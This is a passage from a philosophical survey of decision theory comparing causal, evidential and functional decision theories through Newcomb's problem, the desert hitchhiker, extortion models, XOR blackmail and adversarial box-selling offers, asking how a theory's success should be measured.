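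He takes his method from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied games in which two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails and win a prize if they match. Standard game theory gives neither of them a reason to prefer heads, so they might as well choose at random, which wins half the time. But a large majority of people say "heads", so they win much more often. Schelling concluded that the best rule anyone can find is rational, whatever its justification. Sugden's *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* finds significant similarities between Schelling's analysis and constrained maximisation. An important difference is that once I expect you to say "heads", saying "heads" is the best thing I can do, even by CDT's standards, whereas the hitchhiker in the city has no such reason to pay. Schelling's games are good evidence that we can discover rational rules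 by seeing what works, but they don't show that a successful rule can make it rational to choose the worse of two options.

Greene gives three reasons for testing theories rather than acts. First, he finds it odd to treat rationality as something that holds people back, as bad luck and false beliefs do. If everyone had the same abilities, beliefs and luck, we might expect the most rational people to do best. Second, anyone studying people with limited time and brainpower has to test theories, because an act has the same results however the person chose it. Testing theories for ideal agents too would unite research on ideal agents with research on limited ones. Third, he argues in his dissertation that tying rationality to success makes the concept useful for explanation. We can then predict that rational people will usually do better than irrational ones with equally accurate beliefs, and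 that people will move towards the norms that work, given enough time and varied enough environments.

That prediction doesn't favour cooperators in every population. When a tenth of people are constrained maximisers, the feedback in Gauthier's model pushes everyone towards straightforward maximisation. Greene can accept this, because he supports whichever theory does best under the conditions of the experiment and suspects that none does best under all conditions. But it means that being a constrained maximiser is rational only when enough other people are constrained maximisers too.

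### When the scoring starts

To score a disposition or a theory, we have to decide when to start counting its effects. Greene restates Gauthier's original proposal as the rule that an agent should do an act if, at some earlier time, the plan with the highest expected utility included it. In Newcomb's problem, the best plan before the prediction is to one-box and the best plan after it is to two-box, but the rule doesn't specify which time to use.

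The philosopher Edward McClennen's answer was to use the time at which the agent actually made a resolution. This works for a hitchhiker who resolves in the desert to pay, but not for someone who first hears of the predictor when she is already looking at the boxes. She has had no chance to resolve anything, so under McClennen's theory she should two-box, as a follower of CDT would. Christopher Meacham's "cohesive" theory therefore uses a hypothetical commitment, in which the agent should do what she would have bound herself to do given the beliefs she held before she had any evidence.

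Greene finds this unworkable for a causal reasoner. Suppose the prediction takes place at noon on July 1, 2017. An agent who sets aside all her evidence has to ask whether that moment is still to come, because binding herself to one-box helps only if it is. With a nearly perfect predictor and the usual payoffs, she should one-box if there is more than about one chance in a thousand that the prediction is still to come. But it's hard to say what probability she should give that without any evidence.

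Justin Fisher's *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* is another attempt to repair Gauthier's account. Fisher judges a choice by the disposition it would have been best to have at a "critical point", the last natural opportunity to shape the agent's dispositions before the choice. In Newcomb's problem, this point comes before the agent visits the predictor. For the hitchhiker, it would presumably come before she was stranded. She doesn't need to have made a promise or a plan, because people have dispositions about situations they have never thought about.

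Greene's experiment starts when an agent can adopt a decision theory, and it counts everything that happens as a result. In his dissertation, he develops "inceptive maximisation", under which agents follow the plan that had the highest expected value at the beginning, even if another act now has a higher expected value.

FDT doesn't need a starting time, because its follower takes account of anyone who has modelled her decision procedure, however long ago. Yudkowsky and Soares say she acts as she would ideally have precommitted to act, without the foresight and expense that real commitments need. Greene thinks FDT might avoid Meacham's trouble with dates, but leaves open whether it does.

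All three views tell the hitchhiker to pay. They disagree about Newcomb's problem if the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born. A follower of FDT still takes one box. Greene doesn't count this case as a test of the agent's rationality, because no theory the agent adopts could have influenced the prediction. He says we would be studying the "agent generator", meaning whatever produces agents of one kind or another. On a literal reading of Fisher's definition, the critical point falls within the agent's life and so after the prediction, which favours taking two boxes. Someone could move that point to before the agent existed, but then the disposition being assessed wouldn't be the agent's.

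Greene evaluates a theory that the agent could adopt, Fisher evaluates a disposition that she could have developed, and Yudkowsky and Soares evaluate the output of a procedure that others may have modelled before she existed. Greene and Fisher can each identify a time when having a different theory or disposition would have *caused* a better result. FDT covers more cases, but in these cases its followers' success depends on a non-causal relation between the procedure and the prediction, which a follower of CDT has no reason to care about.

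### From a good disposition to a rational act

Suppose everyone agrees it is good to be someone who pays the driver. The hitchhiker is now standing in front of the cash machine, and the driver can't do anything to her. Does she have a reason to pay?

*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, which criticises this step, argues that rewards for having a disposition needn't make it reasonable to act on it. It quotes a defence of one-boxing in which Rachel two-boxes and Irene one-boxes. According to the defence, Rachel envies only Irene's choice, not her genes or the way she reasons, which suggests that Rachel should have made the same choice. But if Rachel had copied Irene at the last moment, she would most likely have taken an empty box. Irene has the million because she one-boxed and the predictor expected her to. Rachel can wish she had been a different sort of person when the predictor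 made its prediction, but she can't change that by one-boxing now.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue from precommitment. If followers of CDT and EDT knew that they would face two transparent boxes, and could bind themselves in advance to leave the $1,000, they would. Yudkowsky and Soares think that if it is rational to bind yourself to do something, it is also rational to behave predictably as though you had. Schwarz agrees that you should bind yourself if you can, but he points out that this turns your future self into an automaton with no decision left to make, whereas the hitchhiker at the cash machine still has to decide. A reliable disposition to pay works as well as a binding commitment from the driver's side, because it makes no difference to the driver whether a passenger can't keep the money or simply won't. But this explains the driver's behaviour without explaining why the passenger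 should pay.

Their argument from information counts against EDT but not CDT. Ordinarily, a rational agent shouldn't expect free information to make her worse off. But a follower of EDT who was about to face the transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold. If she can't see what is in box B, she will take it alone, and the predictor will foresee this and put the million in it. A follower of FDT never needs the blindfold, and a follower of CDT has no reason to buy one because she takes both boxes with or without it.

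Yudkowsky and Soares say that both arguments get their force from a third, which is that followers of FDT end up with more utility. They argue that news that a beloved daughter follows FDT would be great whatever theory you hold yourself, and that it would be strange to hide decision theory textbooks from her in case she adopted the correct theory and suffered for it. Parents would be glad of the news, at least if they expect her to meet more desert drivers than demons. But what they should hope she does depends on what they already know. If they hear that she is safely in the city, and they care only about her welfare, they should hope that she keeps the $1,000.

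*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes instead that we stop treating the reason to pay as part of decision theory and think of it as something like cooperating with our past selves. The recommendations stay the same but become easier to accept. This suits the hitchhiker fairly well, since her past self got her out of the desert by making a promise. It works less well for someone who comes across two full boxes without warning, because her past self never asked her for anything. A person who feels no obligation to her past self also still needs some other reason to pay.

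On Greene's account of what "rational" means, the rational act is always the one recommended by whichever theory does best in the experiment. People who experiment on acts instead would say that it is always the act that does best. The two sides can agree about the result of every experiment and still disagree about what "rational" means, so the experiments can't settle it. Fisher seems to have seen the problem. He thinks that intuitions about cases give us no strong reason to prefer either his theory or CDT. He proposes to look at what people use the notion of rationality for, and argues that his theory serves those purposes better.

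That is a more promising way to argue, although the answer probably depends on what we are using the word for. When we teach children how to decide, or look for a business partner, we care about lasting dispositions, and it would be odd to recommend a kind of rationality that gets people left in the desert. But people also use the word when working out what to do next. The hitchhiker at the cash machine isn't choosing a disposition or a partner, and it's at least unclear whether Fisher's argument can help her.

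In 1993, Gauthier himself accepted only a weaker version of this step, proposing that it is rational to carry out a plan only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never committed to it. The hitchhiker's plan to pay passes this test, because she ends up $1,000 poorer but alive, and without the commitment she would be dead. Under the same test, someone whose threat has failed should back down, because carrying it out would leave her worse off than if she had never made it. Greene objects that the revised theory does well where success depends on giving assurances but badly where it depends on making threats, since nobody will believe a threat from a person who would back down.

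Gauthier's revised test also treats a blackmailer's victim differently from the hitchhiker. Suppose Schwarz's victim, who faces ruin unless she pays $1, had resolved never to pay, but the blackmailer threatened her by mistake. She would have lost only $1 without the resolution, but she will lose everything if she keeps to it now, so under the test she should pay. A blackmailer who knew she followed this test would have no reason to leave her alone.

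Cooperators are the easiest case for the view that a theory must answer for the problems it attracts. Everyone who reaches the cash machine has already received far more than $1,000 from being the kind of person who pays, so paying is rational even on Gauthier's weaker test. But when a refuser receives a blackmail letter, her disposition has failed to prevent the letter it was supposed to prevent. To show that she should still refuse, a defender of FDT has to count the letters that other refusers never received, or that she never received on other occasions.

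## The view that no fixed set of problems gives a neutral ranking

Suppose an extortionist demands 1 unit of utility and does damage worth 10 if the target refuses. A payer, who gives in to threats, loses 1 each time she is threatened, while a refuser loses 10. Anyone the extortionist leaves alone loses nothing.

Suppose first that everyone receives a threat with probability k, whatever theory they follow. Payers lose k on average and refusers lose 10k, so payers do better unless k is zero, when the two tie.

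Now suppose extortionists react to the people they deal with, threatening every payer but threatening refusers only by mistake, 5% of the time. Payers lose 1 on average, and refusers lose 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. Refusers rank higher, and no fixed distribution over these choices can produce that ranking.

The exact numbers don't matter much. Under a fixed distribution D, the payer's lead over the refuser is:

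payer's score − refuser's score = Σₚ D(p) · [u(payer, p) − u(refuser, p)]

A payer does at least as well as a refuser in every problem here, so every term in the sum, and therefore the total, is at least zero. The same holds for any two theories if one does at least as well as the other in every problem. But if the other theory does better in one problem, it ranks higher under a fixed distribution that puts all the weight on that problem. So the proof covers only cases where one theory does at least as well throughout, though these are the kind people argue about, such as the hitchhiker already in the city or Newcomb's boxes once the predictor has filled them.

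### Splitting the refuser's gain

The refuser's lead of 0.5 is a gain of 0.95 minus a loss of 0.45. She gains 0.95 because she receives threats 95 percentage points less often than a payer, who loses 1 per threat. She loses 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 because she still receives threats 5% of the time, and refusing then loses her 10 when paying would lose her only 1.

For any two theories S and T, the split is:

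score of T − score of S = Σₚ D_T(p) · [u(T, p) − u(S, p)] + Σₚ [D_T(p) − D_S(p)] · u(S, p)

The first sum, *handling*, is how much better or worse T's followers do than S's followers would in the problems that T's followers meet. The second, *exposure*, is how much T's followers gain by meeting a different mix of problems. Under a fixed distribution, D_T and D_S are the same, so exposure is zero and only handling is left.

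We could also make the split by measuring handling on the threats that payers receive and valuing exposure at what refusers lose, which gives −9 for handling and +9.5 for exposure. The total is still 0.5, and handling still counts against the refuser, but we shouldn't attach much meaning to the size of either part alone. Labour economists face the same ambiguity when they divide a wage gap into differences in qualifications and differences in pay for the same qualifications.

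Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, similarly distinguishes doing well because of your opportunities from doing well because of your decisions. He thinks this distinction gives two-boxers a good answer when asked why they aren't rich. He then constructs a new problem in which, he argues, comparing riches is a sound test and followers of EDT fail it.

In *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer called Chloe complains that it is unfair to compare her performance with that of Erica, a one-boxer, because Erica had more money in front of her. Their predictor is right 90% of the time, so with the usual sums Erica wins $799,000 more on average. She gains $800,000 from exposure (her opaque box is full more often) and loses $1,000 from handling (she leaves the other box behind). Chloe and Erica could agree on both figures and still disagree about whether Erica deserves any credit for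 the $800,000.

Schwarz sides with Chloe. He thinks comparing riches is relevant only if everyone faces the same choice, and he imagines hosting a dinner for decision theorists. Guests who have endorsed CDT choose from a five-star menu, while guests who have endorsed EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The better dinners are obviously no evidence for CDT. If all the guests would order the same things from the same menu, the whole difference is exposure. But the host reacts to what his guests endorse, whereas a selective extortionist reacts to what his target would do about the threat. The formula gives the same kind of number in both cases, so we need a further argument to decide which exposure should count.

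### Stable and optimal theories

Something similar happens in machine learning. A bank that predicts who will default on a loan may charge risky borrowers more, which makes them more likely to default. The bank's predictions therefore change the data it learns from. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied such cases under the name "performative prediction" and distinguished two goals for a predictive model. A *stable* model is the best one for the data that result from using it. An *optimal* model gets the best results when we judge each model on the data that result from its own use.

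We can apply both terms to decision theories. A theory is stable if no other theory would do better on the distribution that its own followers face. It is optimal if it has the highest score after everyone has reacted. The invented extortionists give these average payoffs:

| How often threats arrive | Payer | Refuser |
|---|---|---|
| As often as extortionists threaten payers (100%) | −1 | −10 |
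| As often as extortionists threaten refusers (5%) | −0.05 | −0.5 |

Paying is stable and refusing isn't, because payers do better than refusers whether threats are constant or rare. But threats don't stay rare for anyone known to pay. Once extortionists have reacted, payers get −1 and refusers get −0.5, so refusing is optimal.

Suppose a refuser keeps switching to whatever would have worked best in the problems she has recently met. She notices that she would have lost 0.05 by paying, instead of the 0.5 she lost by refusing, so she becomes a payer. Extortionists find out and start threatening her every time. When she checks again, she finds that she would now lose 10 by refusing, and concludes that she was right to switch. She will reach the same conclusion each time she checks, even though she now loses twice as much as she did as a refuser.

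Which of the two properties matters depends on how well and how quickly others notice a change. If she could become a payer in secret, she would lose only 0.05, the best result in the table, so refusing is worthwhile only because the extortionists would react. If the extortionists' targeting error is above 10%, refusers lose more than 1 on average, and paying is both stable and optimal.

### Fixed distributions over whole populations

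There is an obvious way around the proof. Instead of fixing how often people face each choice, we could fix a distribution over whole environments, where an environment includes the other people in it and the rules by which they respond. Write M(e) for the weight on environment e, and D_T,e(p) for the probability that a follower of T meets problem p in that environment. The score is then:

population score of T = Σₑ M(e) · Σₚ D_T,e(p) · u(T, p)

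M is the same for every theory, but the problems people face can still depend on the theory they follow. If all the weight is on selective extortionists with a 5% error, refusers score −0.5 and payers −1, as they should.

Cooper and colleagues formalise the idea of a response rule. They describe a decision problem partly by a "dependence function", which takes the agent's policy and returns the policies of everything that depends on it, such as a predictor or a twin. The agent can randomise, so the function has to specify how others respond to someone who pays only some of the time.

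This matters for the extortionists. Suppose that someone who pays with probability x receives a threat with probability 0.05 + 0.95x, so that people who always pay and people who never pay are treated as before. Her average loss is then (0.05 + 0.95x) × (10 − 9x). Someone who pays half the time loses about 2.9, far more than someone who always pays or never pays, because she attracts many threats and suffers the damage from half of them. Even refusing one threat in ten raises a consistent payer's average loss from 1 to 1.72. So a consistent payer who changes her policy in small steps, and keeps only the steps that reduce her loss, will never become a refuser, even though always refusing would halve her loss.

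Scoring over populations therefore lets a fixed standard account for deterrence, and lets us compare policies that would score the same on a list of ready-made choices. But it gives no reason to choose one M over another, and the ranking depends on that choice. For example, if some extortionists threaten everybody regardless of policy, refusing beats paying only when at least about 95% of extortionists are selective.

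Even without extortion, which policy is best can depend on the mix of other people. *Which decision theory should we use?* illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where it is easy to prove that no strategy is optimal. Suppose one possible partner always cooperates, and another cooperates until you first defect, then always defects. Defecting from the start is best against the first partner, but if the game is long enough, it is better to begin by cooperating with the second. You can't tell them apart before your first move, so no strategy does as well as possible against both.

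Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, gives a method for constructing a problem case against any decision theory. If the method works, every theory does worse than some other theory in at least one case. A simplified example shows why this is plausible. A host works out which of two doors theory T recommends and puts a prize behind the other. A follower of T who doesn't randomise gets nothing, while followers of some cruder rule get the prize.

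T's defenders might reply that the two groups aren't playing the same game, because the host has predicted the choices of T's followers but not those of anyone else. If he instead hid the prize from whoever was choosing, everyone he could predict would lose. Skalse discusses a similar response, which depends on when two decision problems count as equivalent. He notes that the answer that defeats his counterexample would also affect how we compare theories in Newcomb's problem. That seems right, because a two-boxer who found box B empty could also argue that being predicted gave her a different problem from the one that one-boxers faced.

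### When the populations adapt too

So far M has stayed fixed while individuals change theories. But if enough people change, the population of extortionists probably changes too. Where nearly everyone pays, extortionists gain little by finding out who refuses, so indiscriminate threats can be profitable. Where nearly everyone refuses, such threats bring in almost nothing, and the people making them may stop. Each population could then end up with the kind of extortionist that makes its own policy look best. Similarly, Gauthier's constrained maximisers do well only among enough others like themselves.

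How well a theory does also depends on how many people we imagine switching to it. Suppose extortionists can't read individuals and know only how often people in a town usually pay. A single refuser in a town of payers still receives every threat and loses 10. If the whole town refuses, and extortionists then threaten its residents only 5% of the time, each resident loses 0.5 on average. Refusing therefore has a different expected loss for a person deciding how to live than for someone deciding what to teach everybody.

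We could respond by moving up another level and fixing a distribution over starting populations and the rules by which they adapt. At the limit, each "problem" is a complete world, including how everyone in it would react to every theory and how those reactions would change over time. The proof at the start doesn't apply here, because refusers can do better than payers in some of these worlds, so a fixed distribution of this kind could capture the responsive ranking. But we would have to assign weights to complete worlds, and two people who disagree about refusing threats could each find weights that support their view.

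Weighting simpler worlds more heavily, as Legg and Hutter do with environments in their measure of intelligence, could favour agents who pay extortionists. A rule of threatening everybody is simpler than a rule of threatening only those who are likely to pay, so worlds with the first rule would get more weight regardless of how extortionists actually behave.

### The problems people actually meet

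A more practical proposal is to look for the theory with the best trade-offs over the problems we actually expect to face, rather than define an ideal class of problems. It came up in an online discussion of Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can work out the prediction by simulating the predictor. This ability can hurt her, because if she works out that box B is full and so decides to take both boxes, a predictor who foresees this will leave box B empty. A theory that copes well with such problems may do badly on others.

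A great advantage of this is that the weights become an empirical matter. A host who punishes followers of T can be ignored if no such host exists. But the problems we face depend on what we already do. We would find many threats if we surveyed payers and few if we surveyed refusers, but if we simply compared payoffs in those threats, we would conclude in both cases that paying is best. Refusers who took this advice would expect to lose 0.05 but would end up losing 1. To avoid this mistake, we would have to find out how extortionists would respond to a different policy, which is much harder than finding out how often they make threats now.

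Another suggestion is that agents follow a meta-theory, under which they first identify the kind of problem they face and then apply whichever theory does best there. Agents can still lose this way. If they wait until a threat has arrived and then pick the theory with the best outcome from that point on, they will pay, and extortionists who know this will treat them as people who pay. To do better, they would have to consider how the problem arose and what others expected them to do, but the meta-theory would then no longer be neutral in the original dispute.

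With those corrections, the proposal makes sense for someone choosing a policy for particular people in a particular place. But the result is a forecast, and it could be different in the next town.

### Whose standard of success?

So far we have assumed that we agree how well an agent does once the environment is settled. Caspar Oesterheld questions this in his essay *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.*, arguing that there is no agreed measure of whether one theory does better than another, even in a single problem. Finding one may be "decision theory-complete", meaning roughly as hard as settling which decision theory is right. Given a plausible measure, it is fairly easy to find the theory that goes with it, and vice versa.

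*The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory* separates an act from the "supposition rule" that a theory uses to calculate the act's expected payoff. Under EDT's rule, a choice can change the estimate of an earlier prediction, so one-boxing has the higher expected payoff. Under CDT's rule it can't, so two-boxing does. To compare the expected payoffs of the two theories' advice, we have to choose a rule, and each theory comes first under its own.

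Counting the money people win in Newcomb's problem doesn't give a neutral ranking. Nobody doubts that if a thousand people faced the problem, the one-boxers would leave with more. But averaging the winnings by choice estimates the payoff conditional on each choice, which is the quantity EDT tells people to maximise. A follower of CDT wants to know what the same two-boxers would have received if they had left the $1,000 behind, with the boxes already filled, and the averages don't measure that.

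The responsive score is similarly ambiguous. D_T could mean the problems that followers of T actually meet or, as in Sjölander's measure, the problems people would meet if something made them follow T. The two differ if refusers happen to live in places with few extortionists. The second is better for deciding what to teach, but choosing it already means preferring a causal comparison between theories to a statistical one.

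*Decision Theory Anti-realism* lists eight things that "a better decision theory" might mean. One is that the agent would get more if a miracle overrode her programming at the moment of choice and made her follow the theory. Two-boxing wins by this standard, because the miracle comes too late for the predictor to foresee. Another is that people who actually choose as the theory recommends do better, which favours EDT almost by definition. Others move the miracle to the moment when someone first specifies the agent's makeup, or compare programmers who build agents to reason in different ways. The essay concludes that there is no fact about which theory is best until we say which of these we mean, and that there is little to debate once we do. It compares the dispute to an argument about which programming language is best.

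The essay supports this with a joke theory, Floating Decision Theory, which tells people who fall off the Empire State Building to float gently to the ground. Floating would be an excellent outcome, but a falling person can't choose it. The essay suggests that one-boxing and two-boxing are more like floating than they look, because a near-perfect predictor leaves the agent no real possibility of doing anything other than what was predicted. One commenter answered that a theory's job is to handle whatever options a person has, and that a theory isn't defective because floating isn't one of them. This seems a fair answer to the joke, but it leaves open what we should hold fixed when we imagine someone choosing differently.

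Another commenter compared decision theory to the study of materials before modern chemistry. People then had several rough ways of thinking about metals and mixtures, each useful for something, but would have been wrong to conclude that there was no best one. Decision theory may also turn up a concept that makes some of the eight questions look confused and others central. For now, the list shows that two people who say "better" can be comparing different things, though those comparisons may not all be equally useful to someone who has to decide.

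### Four senses of winning

Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, argue more broadly against choosing beliefs and decision rules by how well they perform. They consider four possible meanings of "winning" and find that none gives much guidance by itself.

One principle is to avoid dominated strategies, which are plans you are certain are worse for you than some other plan. Many arguments for standard decision theory show that people who break its rules are open to sure losses. But according to Clifton and DiGiovanni, these arguments establish only that a person should act *as if* she had some set of probabilities and utilities, not which set. In the extortion case, for example, neither paying nor refusing dominates as a plan made in advance, because refusing is better if extortionists make few mistakes and paying is better if they make many. Each plan is therefore reasonable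 given some beliefs about how often extortionists make mistakes.

Winning could also mean doing well in the long run. Some methods try out strategies and favour those with the best record, and under suitable conditions their results provably approach the best possible. The proofs assume endless chances to try again, and Clifton and DiGiovanni object that some mistakes are permanent. They are thinking of decisions about advanced AI and the long-term future, but the objection also applies to a blackmail victim whom one refusal would ruin.

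Other agents' reactions create a further difficulty, because these methods usually measure "regret" by comparing an agent's results with what another strategy would have earned against the same sequence of events. A payer who receives a threat every week has no regret on this measure, since she would have lost ten times as much by refusing those same threats. But she might have received hardly any threats if her strategy had been to refuse. Policy regret accounts for this by letting the sequence change, but to calculate it she would need to know how the sequence would have changed.

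A third option is to do whatever has worked in the past. In *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, Oesterheld (2018) shows that learning this way leads to EDT. The proof is simple, because the average reward that has followed an act is an estimate of the expected reward conditional on that act. Someone who played Newcomb's game many times and repeated whatever had paid best would learn to take one box.

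With extortion, what she learns depends on how she keeps her records. If she records the outcome of each threat, she will see that paying cost 1 and refusing cost 10, and she will learn to pay. If she instead spends some years as a known payer and others as a known refuser, and records her total losses each year, she will learn to refuse. Both sets of records could be accurate. Clifton and DiGiovanni argue that we should trust a past success only to the extent that we think what produced it is still at work. Trusting your gut may work well for judging people's characters but badly for picking stocks. To decide which records are relevant, we need beliefs about what produced the past successes, and basing all of those beliefs on past performance would be circular.

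Finally, we might say that a theory wins if it recommends what already seems right to us. Someone may prefer CDT to EDT because refusing to pay in a particular blackmail case seems to her like the winning move. Clifton and DiGiovanni accept that intuitions can help us guess what will have good consequences. But if we're supposed to judge acts by their consequences, it is odd to judge a theory by whether it recommends the acts we already favored.

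They conclude that we also need principles we accept for reasons other than performance, such as Occam's razor, which favours simpler hypotheses. They would rather suspend judgment where such principles don't settle a question. The extortion case doesn't require so strong a conclusion, because reasonable people may know a fair amount about the extortionists they're likely to meet even if they have no idea how much weight to give each possible population of them.

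People who rank theories by success, as Greene does, have a good reply to part of this view. They don't need a measure that covers all possible worlds, because Greene's experiments compare theories only in the situation the agent believes she is in. Anyone can check that refusing beats paying when extortionists threaten every payer and mistakenly threaten fewer than 10% of refusers.

This reply works better against the worry about weights than against Oesterheld's. Greene's experiment has a definite result only because he has already chosen to vary the theory and not the act. But a parent or teacher deciding which theory to pass on has already made the same choice. They still need to know how often extortionists check whom they're dealing with, and how often they get it wrong.

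## Which reactions to a known theory count as a fair test

Anyone who knows which decision theory a person follows can try to design a problem that she will get wrong. Some of these problems seem to expose a fault in the theory, while others only show that someone wants to punish people for following it. Most people in the debate accept this distinction but disagree about where to draw it.

### A letter for followers of EDT

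Yudkowsky and Soares describe a homeowner who hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether the homeowner would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter only if there are no termites and the homeowner would pay, or if there are termites and the homeowner would refuse. The letter explains all of this. The case is called "XOR blackmail", after the logical operation "exclusive or", because the letter is sent only when exactly one of two conditions holds, that the house has termites or that the homeowner would pay. For simplicity, the predictor never makes mistakes.

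Suppose the letter arrives. A follower of EDT notices that if she pays, the house must be free of termites, so she loses only $1,000. If she refuses, it must have termites, and she loses $1,000,000. So she pays. A follower of CDT refuses, because paying can't affect the termites. A follower of FDT also refuses, because she thinks her answer affects whether the letter comes, but not whether the house has termites.

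Let p be the chance of termites before anyone sends a letter:

| | Termites (chance p) | No termites (chance 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| Someone who would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

Someone who pays and someone who refuses have termites equally often. The payer loses an extra $1,000 whenever her house is sound, an average loss of $1,000 × (1 − p), or $900 if p is 10%. In the original version by Soares and Fallenstein, the target is an artificial agent that plays the stock market and estimates a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. By the same reasoning, an agent that follows EDT would pay any sum below $150 million, and would pay it in the 99.6% of cases where there was no scandal.

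A survey of people holding the letter would make EDT look better, because every payer has lost $1,000 and every refuser has lost $1,000,000. One-boxers make the same sort of comparison in Newcomb's problem, but it is misleading here because the letters go only to payers with sound houses and refusers with infested ones. A follower of EDT can see this before the letter arrives, and with p at 10% she would spend up to $900 to bind herself to refuse.

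Defenders of EDT often say that an agent who knows herself well enough won't treat her own choice as new evidence. This helps in the smoking case, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the homeowner pays even if she already knows she will.

The predictor may have had EDT in mind when she designed the letter, but she would treat someone who pays out of panic the same way, so it is hard for a defender of EDT to complain of discrimination.

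### An offer for followers of CDT

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a similar trap for CDT. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. Both believe her predictions are right 75% of the time, and he has no coin or other random device whose outcome she couldn't predict.

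A box he buys has only a 25% chance of containing $3, so on average he loses $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25. Followers of EDT and FDT keep their dollar.

A follower of CDT treats the contents of the boxes as settled. Let p₀ be his probability that the seller predicted he would buy nothing, and p₁ and p₂ his probabilities that she predicted he would buy box 1 or box 2. She put money in each box unless she predicted he would buy it, so for him box 1 is full with probability p₀ + p₂ and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is a half or more. He expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from buying that box, so he buys it. Once he has chosen, he can infer that the seller probably predicted his choice and left the box empty.

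In a second version, the seller comes to him on Monday, after making her prediction, and offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. He can't commit on Monday to buying nothing on Tuesday. He knows he will buy a box if the sale goes ahead and expects to lose $0.25 on it, so he pays the $0.20. He has lost money for certain, although he could have turned down both offers and lost nothing.

Oesterheld and Conitzer think this is worse for CDT than Newcomb's problem. Followers of any theory earn less than followers of some other theory in a world that rewards people for following the other one. But this buyer could have kept all his money by refusing to buy, and his mistake earns the seller a profit. Few people have a reason to imitate Newcomb's predictor, who gives away a million dollars at a time, but anyone who can predict followers of CDT has a reason to sell them these boxes. This is a clear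 case of a problem that would not exist if nobody followed the theory.

### How causal theorists respond

Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that the seller needs to predict the buyer only slightly better than chance, in reply to the objection that nobody could predict him well enough. Suppose she is right 55% of the time and puts $2.10 in the box she expects him to leave. A follower of CDT would still buy a box, because he would expect to gain at least 5 cents, but he would lose 5.5 cents on average. Most people are probably that predictable. By October 2020, one online program had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors and won 61% more often than it lost. The buyer would do better to toss a coin if he had one, but CDT never strictly prefers tossing a coin to picking the box that looks better. The seller could also empty both boxes if she saw him with a coin.

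Neal gives a more careful argument of this kind in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026). He defends CDT and thinks that people could stage the ordinary Newcomb's problem today, using statistics about who tends to take one box. But he denies that they could stage a variant in which the agent chooses her boxes and then bets on whether the prediction was right. If she uses CDT to compare whole plans, leaning towards one plan makes another look better, so she keeps changing her mind. Neal imagines her pressing a button back and forth until time runs out. She may then expect her final choice to be more or less random, in which case she seems to have little reason to keep trusting the predictor's advertised accuracy.

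The adversarial offer is unstable in a similar way, so this could protect a buyer who keeps wavering. He would be hard to predict and would tend to make money. It doesn't protect a buyer who does the calculation once and acts on it.

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, objects that Oesterheld and Conitzer have the buyer act on beliefs he held before he started deliberating. On the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers, an option must still look best at the moment of choice. Neither box passes this test, and neither does buying nothing, since a buyer who has settled on that should expect to find money in both boxes. So he should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how his indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average and does better than followers of EDT. If she can foresee it, the problem has no stable solution, and Schwarz's theory doesn't supply an answer.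 He then agrees with the critics that buying nothing is better, but he relies on intuition, and he would understand someone who said that rationality gives no guidance here.

*Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (Solomon 2025) defends CDT in a closely related problem. An agent can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that hold $100 between them. If a predictor expected her to take a particular box, it put all $100 in the other one, and if it expected her to take the envelope, it put $50 in each box. Ordinary CDT always favours one of the boxes, because at least one has an expected value of $50 or more. But suppose a risk-averse agent squares the probability of each improvement on the worst outcome. If she thinks it 50% likely that the predictor expected the envelope, and 25% likely for each box, then each box is worth only $31.25 to her, so she takes the envelope.

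The same adjustment helps less with the adversarial offer. If a buyer thinks each box has an even chance of holding $3, the adjustment counts that chance as 0.25, so he values buying a box at 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25 and declines. But once he is confident that he'll decline, he should expect the seller to have foreseen this and filled both boxes. If her errors are evenly spread, each box has an 87.5% chance of holding money, and buying one looks worth about $1.30 even after the adjustment. Solomon accepts that no level of risk aversion favours the safe option under every belief the agent could hold.

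Oesterheld and Conitzer consider some other defenses of CDT. A follower of CDT who chose a whole plan on Monday would avoid the certain loss, but would still buy a box if he faced the offer only once. Another defense is that CDT isn't meant for such situations, which they compare to complaining that a car was tested underwater. They find this unattractive because the offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, the case that is supposed to distinguish CDT from other theories. A more promising repair is for the buyer to consider several sets of probabilities and judge each option by the set least favorable to it. He then buys nothing and still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. So the offer seems to be a serious problem for CDT in its usual form, but it doesn't show that two-boxing is wrong.

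### Problems that single out FDT

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people can also discriminate against followers of FDT, for example by giving $1,000,000 only to people who follow EDT. They don't count such cases against a theory, and their critics mostly agree. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, a critic's post from an earlier round of the argument, imagines roaming gangs that beat up followers of FDT. Its author says that this doesn't make FDT wrong, because acting rationally doesn't always leave you better off.

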